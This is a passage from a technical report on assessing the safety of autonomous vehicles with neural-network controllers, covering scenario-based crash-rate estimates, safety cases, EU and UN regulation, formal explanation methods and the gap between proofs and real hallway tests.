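The cut-in rule is written as a guarantee, since it covers every closing speed and every gap above the threshold. Tests check it only at the speeds and gaps that someone drives or simulates. A manufacturer could offer a reachability proof for the rest, but the usual method is to simulate more cases between those tested on the track.

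Testers can turn scenario results into a crash rate by adding up

R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

where fᵢ is how often scenario i arises per mile and pᵢ is the chance that the car then crashes. Say dangerous cut-ins arise once in 100,000 miles. A thousand simulated cut-ins without a crash show, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 0.3%, so cut-ins add at most three crashes per 100 million miles. A car in ordinary traffic would need 100 million miles to meet a thousand of them. The result is only as good as the simulator and the estimate of f.

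The sum also leaves out every scenario that nobody listed. A scenario that arises once in 10 million miles and always kills one person adds ten deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the US average, and testing the listed scenarios would not reveal it. A road trial of 10 million miles has a 63% chance of encountering it, so road trials remain useful even though they are far too short to establish a death rate. The EU regulation requires makers to extend its list of scenarios through expert analysis and driving data, and to keep monitoring vehicles in service after approval.

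### The safety case

The usual way to combine simulations, track tests, trials and design documents into a judgement is a safety case, rather than a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, says the safety case report should contain a definition of the vehicles and how they will operate, a safety analysis, test results, evidence about safety management at the company responsible for the vehicles, and an argument that all this is complete enough to support the claims.

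Part of a safety case for an imaginary shuttle might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle avoids every cut-in above the legal threshold | 10,000 simulated cut-ins and 60 on a track | Whether the simulated vans swerve the way real ones do |
| It stops safely if a camera fails | Engineers disconnected each camera in turn while it drove | Whether it also notices a dirty camera |
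| The scenario list covers the route | A six-month trial turned up nothing new after the fourth month | The trial ran from April to September, so it had no ice or early darkness |

The format can include any kind of evidence, such as a proof about one manoeuvre or the verified fallback of a runtime guard. It also makes each assumption visible so that reviewers can challenge it, but many reviewers don't yet know what to challenge in machine learning. According to a proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the bodies that approve and test vehicles have no reference point when they audit how a maker develops its AI features.

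### What a software update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. When programmers change a conventional steering law, they can point to the altered lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network can change every weight, so a network that gets better at roundabouts may get worse at something nobody thought to check.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets a new network every month. Unless engineers can show that one version resembles the next, the evidence for each version is limited to its own 10 million miles. A month without a death then shows only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the US average. Pooling the miles of all versions gives the average record of past versions, which may differ from the risk of the current one.

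Simulation results are much easier to renew than road miles after an update, since engineers can rerun thousands of scenarios overnight. They can also feed recorded drives to the old and new networks and examine the moments where the commands differ. Neither check provides much evidence about situations missing from the scenarios or recordings, about which the earlier miles had given some reassurance. A maker who updates often therefore relies more on simulation, and a regulator should ask how well its simulator predicted the crashes and near misses of earlier versions.

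Regulators handle updates mainly by identifying software versions and requiring new approval. In the EU, makers give approval-relevant software an identification number, and each recorded event must be traceable to the version running at the time. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the UN working party on automated vehicles considers that each new version of approval-relevant AI software needs its own approval, and the carmakers' association OICA agreed. The FIA slides go further and rule out networks that keep learning while the car is driving, because test results would soon stop applying to the car.

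### What the rules require of a learned controller

Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers to show that their vehicles are free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). Because the comparison is overall, a car with a rare fatal fault can meet the requirement by being safer than human drivers everywhere else, whereas a proof that the car never enters an unsafe set doesn't let safety in some situations offset danger in others.

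Makers must also describe the design in their application. They must outline the software architecture (a block diagram is enough), state how they determined the system's logic, and explain in general terms how the vehicle stays safe when something fails. The authority then checks the safety argument through spot checks and tests. The regulation's performance requirements do not call for a formal proof or an explanation of why a network gives a particular steering command.

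The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added stricter rules for automated valet parking in March 2026. At speeds up to 30 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid every collision with anything in its path, without the time threshold that applies on roads. Testers place an object behind curves, at the tops and bottoms of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that cannot detect toddlers could therefore pass with a larger dummy unless the authority objects. The authority has grounds to object because the general rules for parking call for special attention to children and prams.

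The UN rules are newer and rely even less on fixed tests. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the texts hold automated driving to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, and makers must support their safety case with a mix of simulation, track tests and real-world data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

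One text, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for participating countries to recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

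Cars with a supervising driver are regulated under separate rules. UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible, and it too is neutral about technology. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, from the road-safety group ETSC, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority granted Tesla's FSD (Supervised) provisional EU approval in April 2026. ETSC wants the Commission to pause before extending that approval across the EU, partly because US federal investigations into the system are still open.

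Under Article 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. One of those requirements is that the people who deploy a system can interpret its output, so future vehicle rules could still include a duty to explain.

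In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal vehicle standards, and the safety regulator NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a dispute over whether voluntary federal guidance on automated driving is enough or performance standards should be mandatory. States also set their own rules, and California has strict testing requirements while those in Arizona and Texas are looser. Courts may demand more than regulators do. Williams (2026), in *Autonomous vehicle liability insights*, writes that liability increasingly depends on whether companies can support their safety claims with an evidence-based safety case.

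Industry standards cover the engineering in more detail. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a chip that corrupts a steering command. It recommends, but does not require, formal verification for software in its two most critical classes. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, which is how learned controllers typically fail. For example, the computer can run the network correctly and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains, and it focuses on machine learning without covering deep networks in detail. UL 4600 specifies what a safety case for an autonomous product must cover, but leaves the design and the choice of evidence to the manufacturer.

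A maker can therefore strengthen its case under most of these texts with a proof or an explanation, but they do not bar a large network just because nobody can verify or explain it.

### Explaining a crash afterwards

Behavioural tests yield rates, which cannot establish what happened in a particular crash. Balcombe (2023) gives the example of a girl called Molly, who is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her. Nobody sees the collision, and Balcombe asks how the driving software can explain it. Even if the fleet is twice as safe as human drivers, her parents cannot learn from that figure what happened to her, and a court cannot use it to divide the blame between the sensor supplier, the software developer and the operator.

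Some researchers conclude that explanation is part of safety. A University of York page argues that an accountable vehicle must let users, developers and regulators understand what it has seen, done and planned, and why. Another York page calls for concrete regulatory guidelines on explaining both a vehicle's individual actions and the way a company designs and manages it. Explanation also has a practical safety benefit, because engineers who don't know why the car hit Molly can't tell whether the next update has removed the cause or only changed the conditions under which it appears.

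York's example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators could reconstruct this because the software kept a list of classified objects between perception and planning, which a network that turns pixels directly into steering does not have.

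The EU regulation requires the vehicle to log events such as a detected collision, the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a system failure. Each entry includes the date, time, position and software version, and the reason for the event "as appropriate". If the car never reacted to Molly, the log might show a collision with no emergency manoeuvre before it. Investigators would learn that the car failed to respond, but not whether the camera missed her, the network classified her as a shadow or the planner predicted that she would stop. The timestamps also need to be accurate only to one second, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that time.

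The list of required data does not include camera images or lidar scans. If vehicles stored the last half minute of both, engineers could replay the drive through the same version of the network, mask Molly or change her speed, and see when the command changes. This would work for any design and would not rely on the network's own explanation of itself. For regulators who want to stay neutral about technology, requiring that crashes be replayable looks more useful than a general requirement that systems be explainable.

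### An experiment on public roads

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about vehicles whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. Regulation 2022/1426 limits where these vehicles drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of its mechanisms, and moves much of the checking onto the road and into the years after approval. Eriksson concludes that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after launch, and that the public become subjects in an experiment with no end date.

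The arithmetic supports him on the facts, since nobody can collect 30 million hours before putting a vehicle on the market. Whether this makes the system unacceptable depends partly on how much harm the experiment can do before somebody stops it. The EU has capped most driverless vehicle types at 1,500 registrations a year. That many vehicles, driving twelve hours a day, cover 6.6 million hours a year. If they met the indicative criterion, they would cause about one death every eighteen months. If they were ten times worse, they would cause six or seven deaths a year, which the authorities would notice.

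The March 2026 amendment clears the way to lift the cap for valet parking, a sensible place to start because speeds are low. An official answer to a member of the European Parliament, reproduced by EFA (2026), calls the cap the biggest remaining barrier for highly automated vehicles, but adds that current deployment is far below the limit. The same answer defends the EU's practice of certifying vehicles before they enter the market, whereas other countries let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

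OICA, the carmakers' association, argued that AI doesn't need a new kind of rule because the existing UN vehicle regulations still work for machine learning as cars currently use it, according to a summary of its position paper by GlobalAutoRegs. Canada's expert also preferred technology-neutral requirements. France's expert had earlier raised concerns about transparency and stressed that authorities must be able to check that such systems function properly. The FIA accepts part of Eriksson's description but doesn't share his alarm. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology. The UN drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

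Revising rules as evidence comes in is reasonable, but it works only if people with no stake in the result can see the evidence. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, argues that Europe's arrangements for transparency and investigation have not kept pace with vehicle software. Regulators could fix much of this without examining the inside of any network. If they required makers to publish hours driven, crashes and software versions for each type of vehicle, outsiders could do the mileage calculation themselves.

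## Can an explanation carry a guarantee?

If EU vehicle rules ever require explanations, authorities will need a way to tell correct ones from merely plausible ones. People who insist on proof regard saliency maps and written reasons as guesses, while those who want explanations object that a safety proof doesn't make any individual decision easier to understand. Researchers in formal explainability try to satisfy both groups by proving that explanations are correct.

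Some explanations already come with a limited guarantee. A surrogate with a proven worst-case error describes the network to within that error. In the Concept-Wrapper Network, the scene can affect the choice of trajectory only through the concept units. Formal explainability proves which inputs force a particular decision, without changing the network.

### Inputs that force a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, held at their actual values, forces the decision whatever the other inputs do within a stated range. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the decision at x if

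decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in the range with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

Take the steering controller

u = −0.5e − ψ + 0.1c

where e is the offset to the left of the lane centre, from −1 to 1 metre, ψ is the heading error, from −0.2 to 0.2 radians, and c is the bend in the road ahead, from −1 for a sharp right to 1 for a sharp left. A negative u steers right. At e = 0.8, ψ = 0.1 and c = 0 the command is −0.5.

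With e fixed at 0.8, u stays between −0.7 and −0.1 for every heading and every bend, so the offset alone is a sufficient reason for steering right. The heading alone is not sufficient, because u can be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.5 when only ψ is fixed. Which inputs the reason must include also depends on what counts as the same decision. If u has to stay within 0.15 of −0.5, the reason must include both e and ψ, and if u has to stay within 0.05, it must include all three inputs.

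The full set of inputs is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one. A network verifier, which computes bounds on the output over a whole set of inputs, can shrink it:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Let one input vary over its range, together with any inputs that are already free.
3. Ask the verifier whether any combination changes the decision.
4. If none does, leave the input free. If the verifier finds one, fix the input again and keep the combination as a counterexample.
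5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining input.

In the example, the verifier can free c and then ψ, but freeing e as well would let the car steer left. The resulting reason is minimal, meaning that no input can be dropped from it. If the verifier runs out of time on an input, the tool keeps that input fixed, so the reason is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

A minimal reason need not be the smallest one. Suppose a car brakes if its radar reports an obstacle or if both of its cameras do, and all three currently report one. The tool ends up with the two cameras as the reason if it frees the radar first, or with the radar alone if it frees the cameras first. Finding a minimal reason takes one query per input, so 21 for the hallway car's lidar distances, although each query can be hard. Finding the smallest is harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks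 with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is complete for a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

### VeriX and the taxiing aircraft

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this procedure to image networks. It frees the pixels in order of influence, starting with those that change the output least when altered alone. This usually gives much smaller reasons than a random order.

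Their closest example to driving is an aircraft that has to stay on a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A separate controller steers. The picture has only 27 by 54 grey pixels. The proof shows that the estimate stays within a set tolerance even if every free pixel changes by up to 5% of its brightness range.

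The reasons contained the centre line and a more distant line, as one would expect, and in some pictures also an empty patch at the bottom middle. Wu and colleagues think the network uses the absence of a line there as evidence of where the aircraft is.

The time per explanation depends heavily on the network. On the same pictures, with a range of 3%, a network with two layers of 10 units took 115 seconds, one with two layers of 30 took 387 seconds, and a small convolutional network took 8,815 seconds, or almost two and a half hours.

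Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, a tool that picks out patches of an image and estimates by sampling whether they are enough to determine the classification. For 100 traffic signs, they pasted each set of patches onto 1,000 other images. Only 15 of the 100 explanations preserved the classification every time, and in one case the classifier labeled a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. VeriX's explanations came with a proof, but the comparison favors VeriX because its proof for traffic signs covered changes of at most 0.5% of the brightness range, whereas the test of Anchors replaced the whole background.

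The size of the range is the main weakness of these proofs. A 5% change in each pixel may represent slightly different light, but a pedestrian stepping into view changes many pixels by far more, so the guarantee does not cover the events a driver worries about. A narrow range can also make the minimal reason empty, as happened with one handwritten zero for which the network gave the same answer under every change of up to 1%. With a wide range, the reason can grow to cover most of the image.

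### Faster searches since VeriX

Later tools try to use fewer or easier verifier queries. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes VeriX+, which uses binary search to free many pixels with one query and chooses a better order for checking pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts from a smaller, abstract version of the network and refines it only as much as necessary.

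*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many inputs at once by using a budget. In the steering example, u is −0.5, so the free inputs together must raise it by less than 0.5. The bend can add at most 0.1 and the heading at most 0.3, so both fit within the budget together. The offset can add up to 0.9, which exceeds it. For a network, these maximum contributions are computed from CROWN's linear bounds.

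Testing each input separately would not be enough. At e = 0.5, ψ = 0.1 and c = 0, the command u is −0.35. Changing only the heading or only the bend cannot make the car turn left, but changing both can raise u by 0.4, which is enough to turn it left.

For controllers that add up a separate term for each input, as this one does, starting with the inputs that can do the least to change the direction and freeing those first gives the smallest possible reason for it. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies neural networks with this additive structure. In ordinary networks the inputs interact, so the linear bounds are loose and the reason may include inputs that a more exact verifier could free.

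*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a tool that sorts pixels into three groups: those proven not to matter, those for which it found a counterexample, and those the verifier could not settle in time.

| Tool | Image | Allowed change per input | Inputs in the reason | Time per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | traffic sign | 0.5% | 357 | 854 s | Wu and colleagues |
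| VeriX+ | traffic sign | 1% | 338 | 185 s | Boumazouza and colleagues |
| FAME | traffic sign | 1% | 322 | 7.4 s | Boumazouza and colleagues |
| FaVeX | handwritten digit | 25% | 457 | 4,447 s | De Palma and colleagues |

Only the VeriX+ and FAME figures come from the same network. FAME's advantage there is mostly speed. On another traffic-sign network, its reasons were slightly larger than those of VeriX+ (333 inputs versus 313).

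The FaVeX result is the most relevant to cars because its largest network has about 17 million parameters, nearly 70 times as many as PilotNet. But that network was trained to be provably robust, and the digit images had only 784 pixels each, so an explanation with 457 pixels covers more than half the image. FaVeX found counterexamples for 207 of those 457 pixels. The standard method took about four hours per digit and found none.

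These running times are too long for a driver, who needs an explanation within seconds. An investigator who wants to know why a car braked in one frame could wait two hours, but the method would also have to work on a full-size camera image and an ordinarily trained network.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

Researchers can also compare attribution scores with formal reasons. João Marques-Silva and his colleagues call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a higher score than a relevant one, and can even give the relevant one a score of zero.

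A braking controller with two inputs is enough to show this. It commands the following braking, in metres per second squared:

| | Red light ahead | No red light |
|---|---|---|
| Another car close in front | 3 | 3 |
| No car close in front | 4 | 0 |

When a car is close in front and the light is red, the command is 3. The car is a sufficient reason for this command, since the command is 3 whatever color the light is. The red light is not sufficient, because the command would be 4 if the light were red and there were no car. The light belongs to no minimal sufficient reason and is therefore irrelevant.

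Shapley scores average how much the command moves as each input takes its actual value, over all orders. Let v be the average command over the inputs that are still open, with all four combinations equally likely. Then v is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 once the car is known, 3.5 once the light is known and 3 with both, so

φ(car) = ½(3 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3.5) = 0

φ(light) = ½(3.5 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3) = 0.5

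The light gets all the credit, although changing it would not have changed the command. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings also occur in functions with yes-or-no inputs and output, for any number of inputs.

A defender of Shapley scores can reply that they measure what moved the command away from its average, and a red light does raise the average command from 2.5 to 3.5. The result also depends on treating all four combinations as equally common. If the light is red only a tenth of the time, which is more realistic, the car's score rises from zero to 0.4. But the light's score rises to 0.9, so the light still wrongly ranks above the car.

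A better reply is that the problem is the choice of v. If v is 1 when the known inputs are a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, the same formula gives the car a score of 1 and the light a score of 0, and an irrelevant input always scores 0. This requires a verifier query for each set of inputs.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes the stronger claim that using Shapley values in high-risk domains will inevitably lead people to overlook important inputs. The proofs don't support "inevitably", because they show only that misleading scores exist. The paper also reports that such scores occur rather often in yes-or-no classifiers, but neither finding gives the rate for a driving network. The danger is greatest when an investigator uses an untested score to assign blame for a crash.

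### Counterexamples as explanations

A failed proof can explain more than a successful one, because a verifier that finds a real violation can return the starting state and the trajectory that follows, and an engineer can replay them. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong controller this way. If the verifier returns "unknown", there is no trajectory to inspect.

A counterexample shows where the controller fails, and a sufficient reason can help show why. For the three-unit steering network with the hidden fault, a verifier might return a counterexample in which the car starts 45 centimetres left of centre and parallel to the lane. If the offset stays at 45 centimetres, the network steers left for every heading within four degrees of the lane. Within that range, the offset alone is a sufficient reason for the wrong turn, so the engineer knows to trace the offset through the weights.

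Counterexamples and sufficient reasons are also linked mathematically. A set of inputs is contrastive if changing them can change the decision. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one input from every contrastive set, because otherwise all the inputs in some contrastive set could vary and change the decision. For the car with a radar and two cameras, the smallest contrastive sets are the radar with the first camera and the radar with the second. The radar is in both sets, and the two cameras together also include one input from each. A tool can therefore collect contrastive sets, which are often easy to find, and compute the smallest sufficient reason from them.

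### From one command to a whole run

Each reason so far concerns one command at one instant, but safety depends on the car's trajectory. A proof that the offset forces the car to steer right doesn't show that it steers right soon enough, or that steering right is safe. VeriX also explains wrong outputs, so an explanation from it doesn't show that the output is correct.

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to a sequence of commands and test it on networks for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Each network has two layers of 32 units and receives seven lidar distances, 30 degrees apart, plus the angle and distance to a target. It chooses whether to go forward, turn left or turn right. The team looks for inputs that, if fixed at particular steps, force the network to produce the same sequence of up to eight actions,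 whatever the other inputs are.

Explaining every step separately produced reasons with 24 inputs on average. Taking the robot's motion into account reduced this to six. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, each lidar distance moves to the neighbouring beam, so fixing it at one step also fixes it at the next. Using the motion also eliminated some counterexamples for single steps, because the robot could not reach those readings from the steps before. However, it raised the average time from one second to about 13 minutes.

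The team then used two popular attribution tools, SHAP and LIME, to select the same number of inputs as in the shortest proven reason. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one decision. For single steps, SHAP's selection was sufficient in 23% of cases and LIME's in 20%. For longer runs, neither exceeded about 2%. Neither tool is designed to find sufficient sets, so their scores may still be useful, but the highest-scoring inputs rarely guarantee the decision.

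Even a proven reason for a whole run guarantees only that the robot repeats the same actions. If the robot hit a wall, the reason explains the turns that led to the collision. The motion model is also very simple, since it covers turns on the spot, which don't change the distance to the target. For a moving car, every distance changes with speed and steering, so the tool would need the same plant equations as a reachability proof. An engineer who has those equations should usually try to prove safety first, then explain only the runs that fail.

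### Properties nobody thought to specify

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. In the cruise-control benchmark, the specification sets a minimum gap to the car in front but has no requirement about the car behind. A network could satisfy it and still cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for no reason.

One example is the network that brakes when the dashboard light comes on. Engineers might try to prove that it brakes for pedestrians, using small variations of all recorded frames that contain a pedestrian as the input set. The light is on in every such frame, so the proof could succeed. If a saliency map showed that the network relies on the light, the engineers could add the missing property, that the network must brake for a pedestrian whether or not the light is on. The verifier would immediately find a violation.

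A sufficient reason would also reveal the light's role if its range included frames with the light on and no pedestrian. The light alone forces the braking, and the pedestrian is not part of any minimal reason. If the range covered only small pixel changes, neither the light nor the pedestrian could appear or disappear, and the reason might show nothing unusual. Choosing a useful range requires already having some suspicion of what might be wrong.

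*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) seeks to explain why a controller succeeded or failed over a whole run. It argues that identifying specific failure modes can guide training and improve the controller's design. A successful safety proof for a fixed specification does not identify these failure modes.

Explanations are not guaranteed to reveal a missing property. Whether they do depends on which decisions an engineer examines and whether the engineer notices something odd. It is easy to see that a dashboard light is the wrong reason for braking, but harder to notice a slight dependence on the colour of the road surface. A minimal reason can also leave out an input that affects the controller's output. In the steering example, the offset is the whole reason for steering right, although the bend still changes how sharply the car turns.

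The empty patch of taxiway shows how explanation and verification can work together. Once engineers know that the network relies on the absence of a line there, they can ask what happens if tyre marks or snow cover the patch, and give the verifier a range of inputs that includes these cases. Few people would have included them in the first specification. An authority that receives a safety proof should therefore ask how the maker chose the properties to prove, and which of them came from studying the network's decisions.

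## Does a proof about a model hold for the car?

Even if a maker has proved all the right properties, the proof applies to equations that model the car, not to the car itself. Engineers call the difference between a system's modeled and real behavior the sim-to-real gap. One view is that this gap makes a proof worthless on the road, while the opposing view is that engineers can at least learn from a proof what must be true of the road for the guarantee to hold. The hallway car is a good test of both views because the team that verified its networks also ran them on the car in a real hallway.

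### What a proof takes for granted

The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre forces, so the modelled car always follows the turn set by its front wheels. At full lock and 2.4 metres per second, the hallway car turns with a radius of 1.68 metres, which requires a sideways acceleration of 2.4²/1.68 = 3.4 metres per second squared. The tyres can supply this only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.35. Rubber on a clean, dry floor grips much better than that, but on a wet or dusty floor the car might slide wide of its modelled path.

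A proof that ignores delay may not hold for the car. The Lyapunov proof for the classical law δ = −0.5e − 0.95ψ assumed that the wheels respond at once. If each command takes 0.3 seconds to reach them, a car that starts 20 centimetres left of the lane centre swings 11 centimetres past the centre and then back out to 26 centimetres on the left, further off than it began. The proof is still correct for a loop without delay.

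Differences in arithmetic matter less. Some verifiers treat a network's output as an exact number, whereas the car's computer rounds after every operation, but the difference is normally far too small to affect the steering. It can matter if the maker compresses the network after the proof, such as by storing each weight in 8 bits, because the car then runs a different network from the one in the proof.

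Engineers can measure friction and delay on a test track and enlarge the computed sets to allow for them. Ivanov and colleagues note that existing techniques can bound the error of a motion model in the same way, but they regard perception as the larger source of uncertainty. A sensor's readings depend on its surroundings, such as the surface of a wall or the angle of the sun, and a proof about a controller that uses those readings requires a formula for the whole scan or image.

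### About 40 rays out of 1,081

In the hallway, that formula comes from geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a lidar ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading should be d/cos φ. For a wall 75 centimetres away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by 2.5 millimetres at φ = 10 degrees but by 48 centimetres at 80 degrees. A small uncertainty in heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in the readings from rays that run almost parallel to a wall.

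Corners cause a second difficulty because a ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and each wall has its own formula. When the current set of states allows rays to hit more than one wall, the tool has to follow every combination as a separate path, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 rays. The team trained networks that read 21, 41 or 61 of them and tried to verify each one with the tool Verisig. Both attempts with 61 rays failed. The largest scan Verisig could handle had 41 rays, and even that proof is incomplete because two of the 100 pieces of the starting band were still unfinished after 24 hours.

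For the 21-ray networks, the team cut the 20-centimetre starting band into pieces half a centimetre wide and verified each piece separately. If that failed, they tried widths of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. The ten successful proofs took between two days of processor time (40 pieces at about 79 minutes each) and 19 days (100 pieces at 4.7 hours each), although an 80-core machine could work on many pieces at once.

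The network accounted for 8% to 12% of this time when it had 64 units per layer and 17% to 20% when it had 128. The tool spent the rest on the car's motion and the lidar geometry, so even an instant method for analyzing the network would have saved at most 20% of the time.

### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The team then drove all twelve 21-ray networks in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each network drove ten seven-second runs in each of two settings. Some surfaces in the hallway reflected the laser beam away from the car, so the lidar failed to detect them. The team covered most of these surfaces for the first setting and left the hallway as it was for the second.

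Half of the networks were trained with DDPG, a trial-and-error algorithm, and half with TD3, a later version designed to train more stably. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Training and units per layer | Proved safe | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, first network | yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64, second network | yes | 9 | 2 |
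| DDPG, 64, third network | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, first network | yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, second network | yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128, third network | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64, three networks | yes | 8, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9 |
| TD3, 128, three networks | yes | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 5, 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe. The team traced the crashes to lidar faults that the covering had not removed. With the surfaces uncovered, only 72 runs (60%) were safe. Two networks with a proof had zero and two safe runs, while one without a proof had eight.

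A proof was a poor guide to how a network would drive. In the covered hallway, the proved networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the unproved ones in 19 of 20. The proved networks did better in the uncovered hallway, where they were safe in 64 of 100 runs and the unproved ones in 8 of 20, but the training algorithm made far more difference than the proof. All six TD3 networks had proofs and did well. Among the DDPG networks, those with a proof were safe in 14 of 40 runs (35%) and those without in 8 of 20 (40%).

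The samples are so small that nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The study's 2019 preprint lists the first two DDPG networks with 128 units as unproved and gives nine safe runs instead of five for one TD3 network, so no conclusion should rest on a single row. The road test was easier to pass than the proved property, which required the car to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls.

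How hard a network was to verify did give some indication of how it would perform on the car. All the TD3 proofs worked with half-centimetre pieces, while three of the four DDPG proofs needed smaller ones. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, and such a network could be expected to perform worse when rays go missing. But the sign is unreliable, because the DDPG network with only two safe runs was also verified with half-centimetre pieces.

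The team reproduced the failures in simulation by making five rays vanish at random near the corner, as in the scans recorded before real crashes. Four of the proved networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. Since all four crashed in some simulations, no sound proof that allowed for these faults could have shown any of them to be safe. The team also tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but could not produce one with the algorithms they used.

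### From 21 distances to 30,000 pixel values

Verification tools have become much faster since then. But every controller in the 2026 competition has fewer inputs than the hallway car's 21, and a camera image supplies thousands.

Newer work on cameras treats the image as a function of the car's state rather than as separate pixel inputs. Let s be the state, P(s) the image the camera takes in that state and C the controller. The command is C(P(s)), which has only as many inputs as the state has variables. If someone can write P as a formula or a network, a tool can pass a set of states through P, C and the motion equations in turn, as in ordinary reachability analysis. The proof then depends on how well P matches the camera.

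One way to get P is to start from a known scene and calculate how its parts move. Suppose a white line one pixel wide, on a black road, shifts to the right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1. The pixel it leaves has brightness 1 − s and the pixel it enters has brightness s. If a tool bounds each pixel separately, between 0 and 1, its set includes images with no line and images with a line twice as wide. Keeping both brightnesses as formulas in s excludes these images, because the two always add up to 1.

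*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends this to scenes in which several objects move differently. The method splits the scene into parts, such as the cart and the pole in cart-pole, and describes how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes. It bounds every pixel of each part with linear formulas, blends the parts into one image, and uses CROWN's linear bounds to pass the result through the controller.

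Estornell and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The computed sets were sound and stayed useful for several steps, but they grew looser with time and generally with image resolution. The method assumes that the picture consists of known parts that move exactly as described, which is much harder to meet on a street with shadows, rain and unfamiliar vehicles than with a drawn pole on a plain background. The researchers consider the method well suited to simulation and say that real scenes would need further sim-to-real guarantees.

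### Letting a network draw the images

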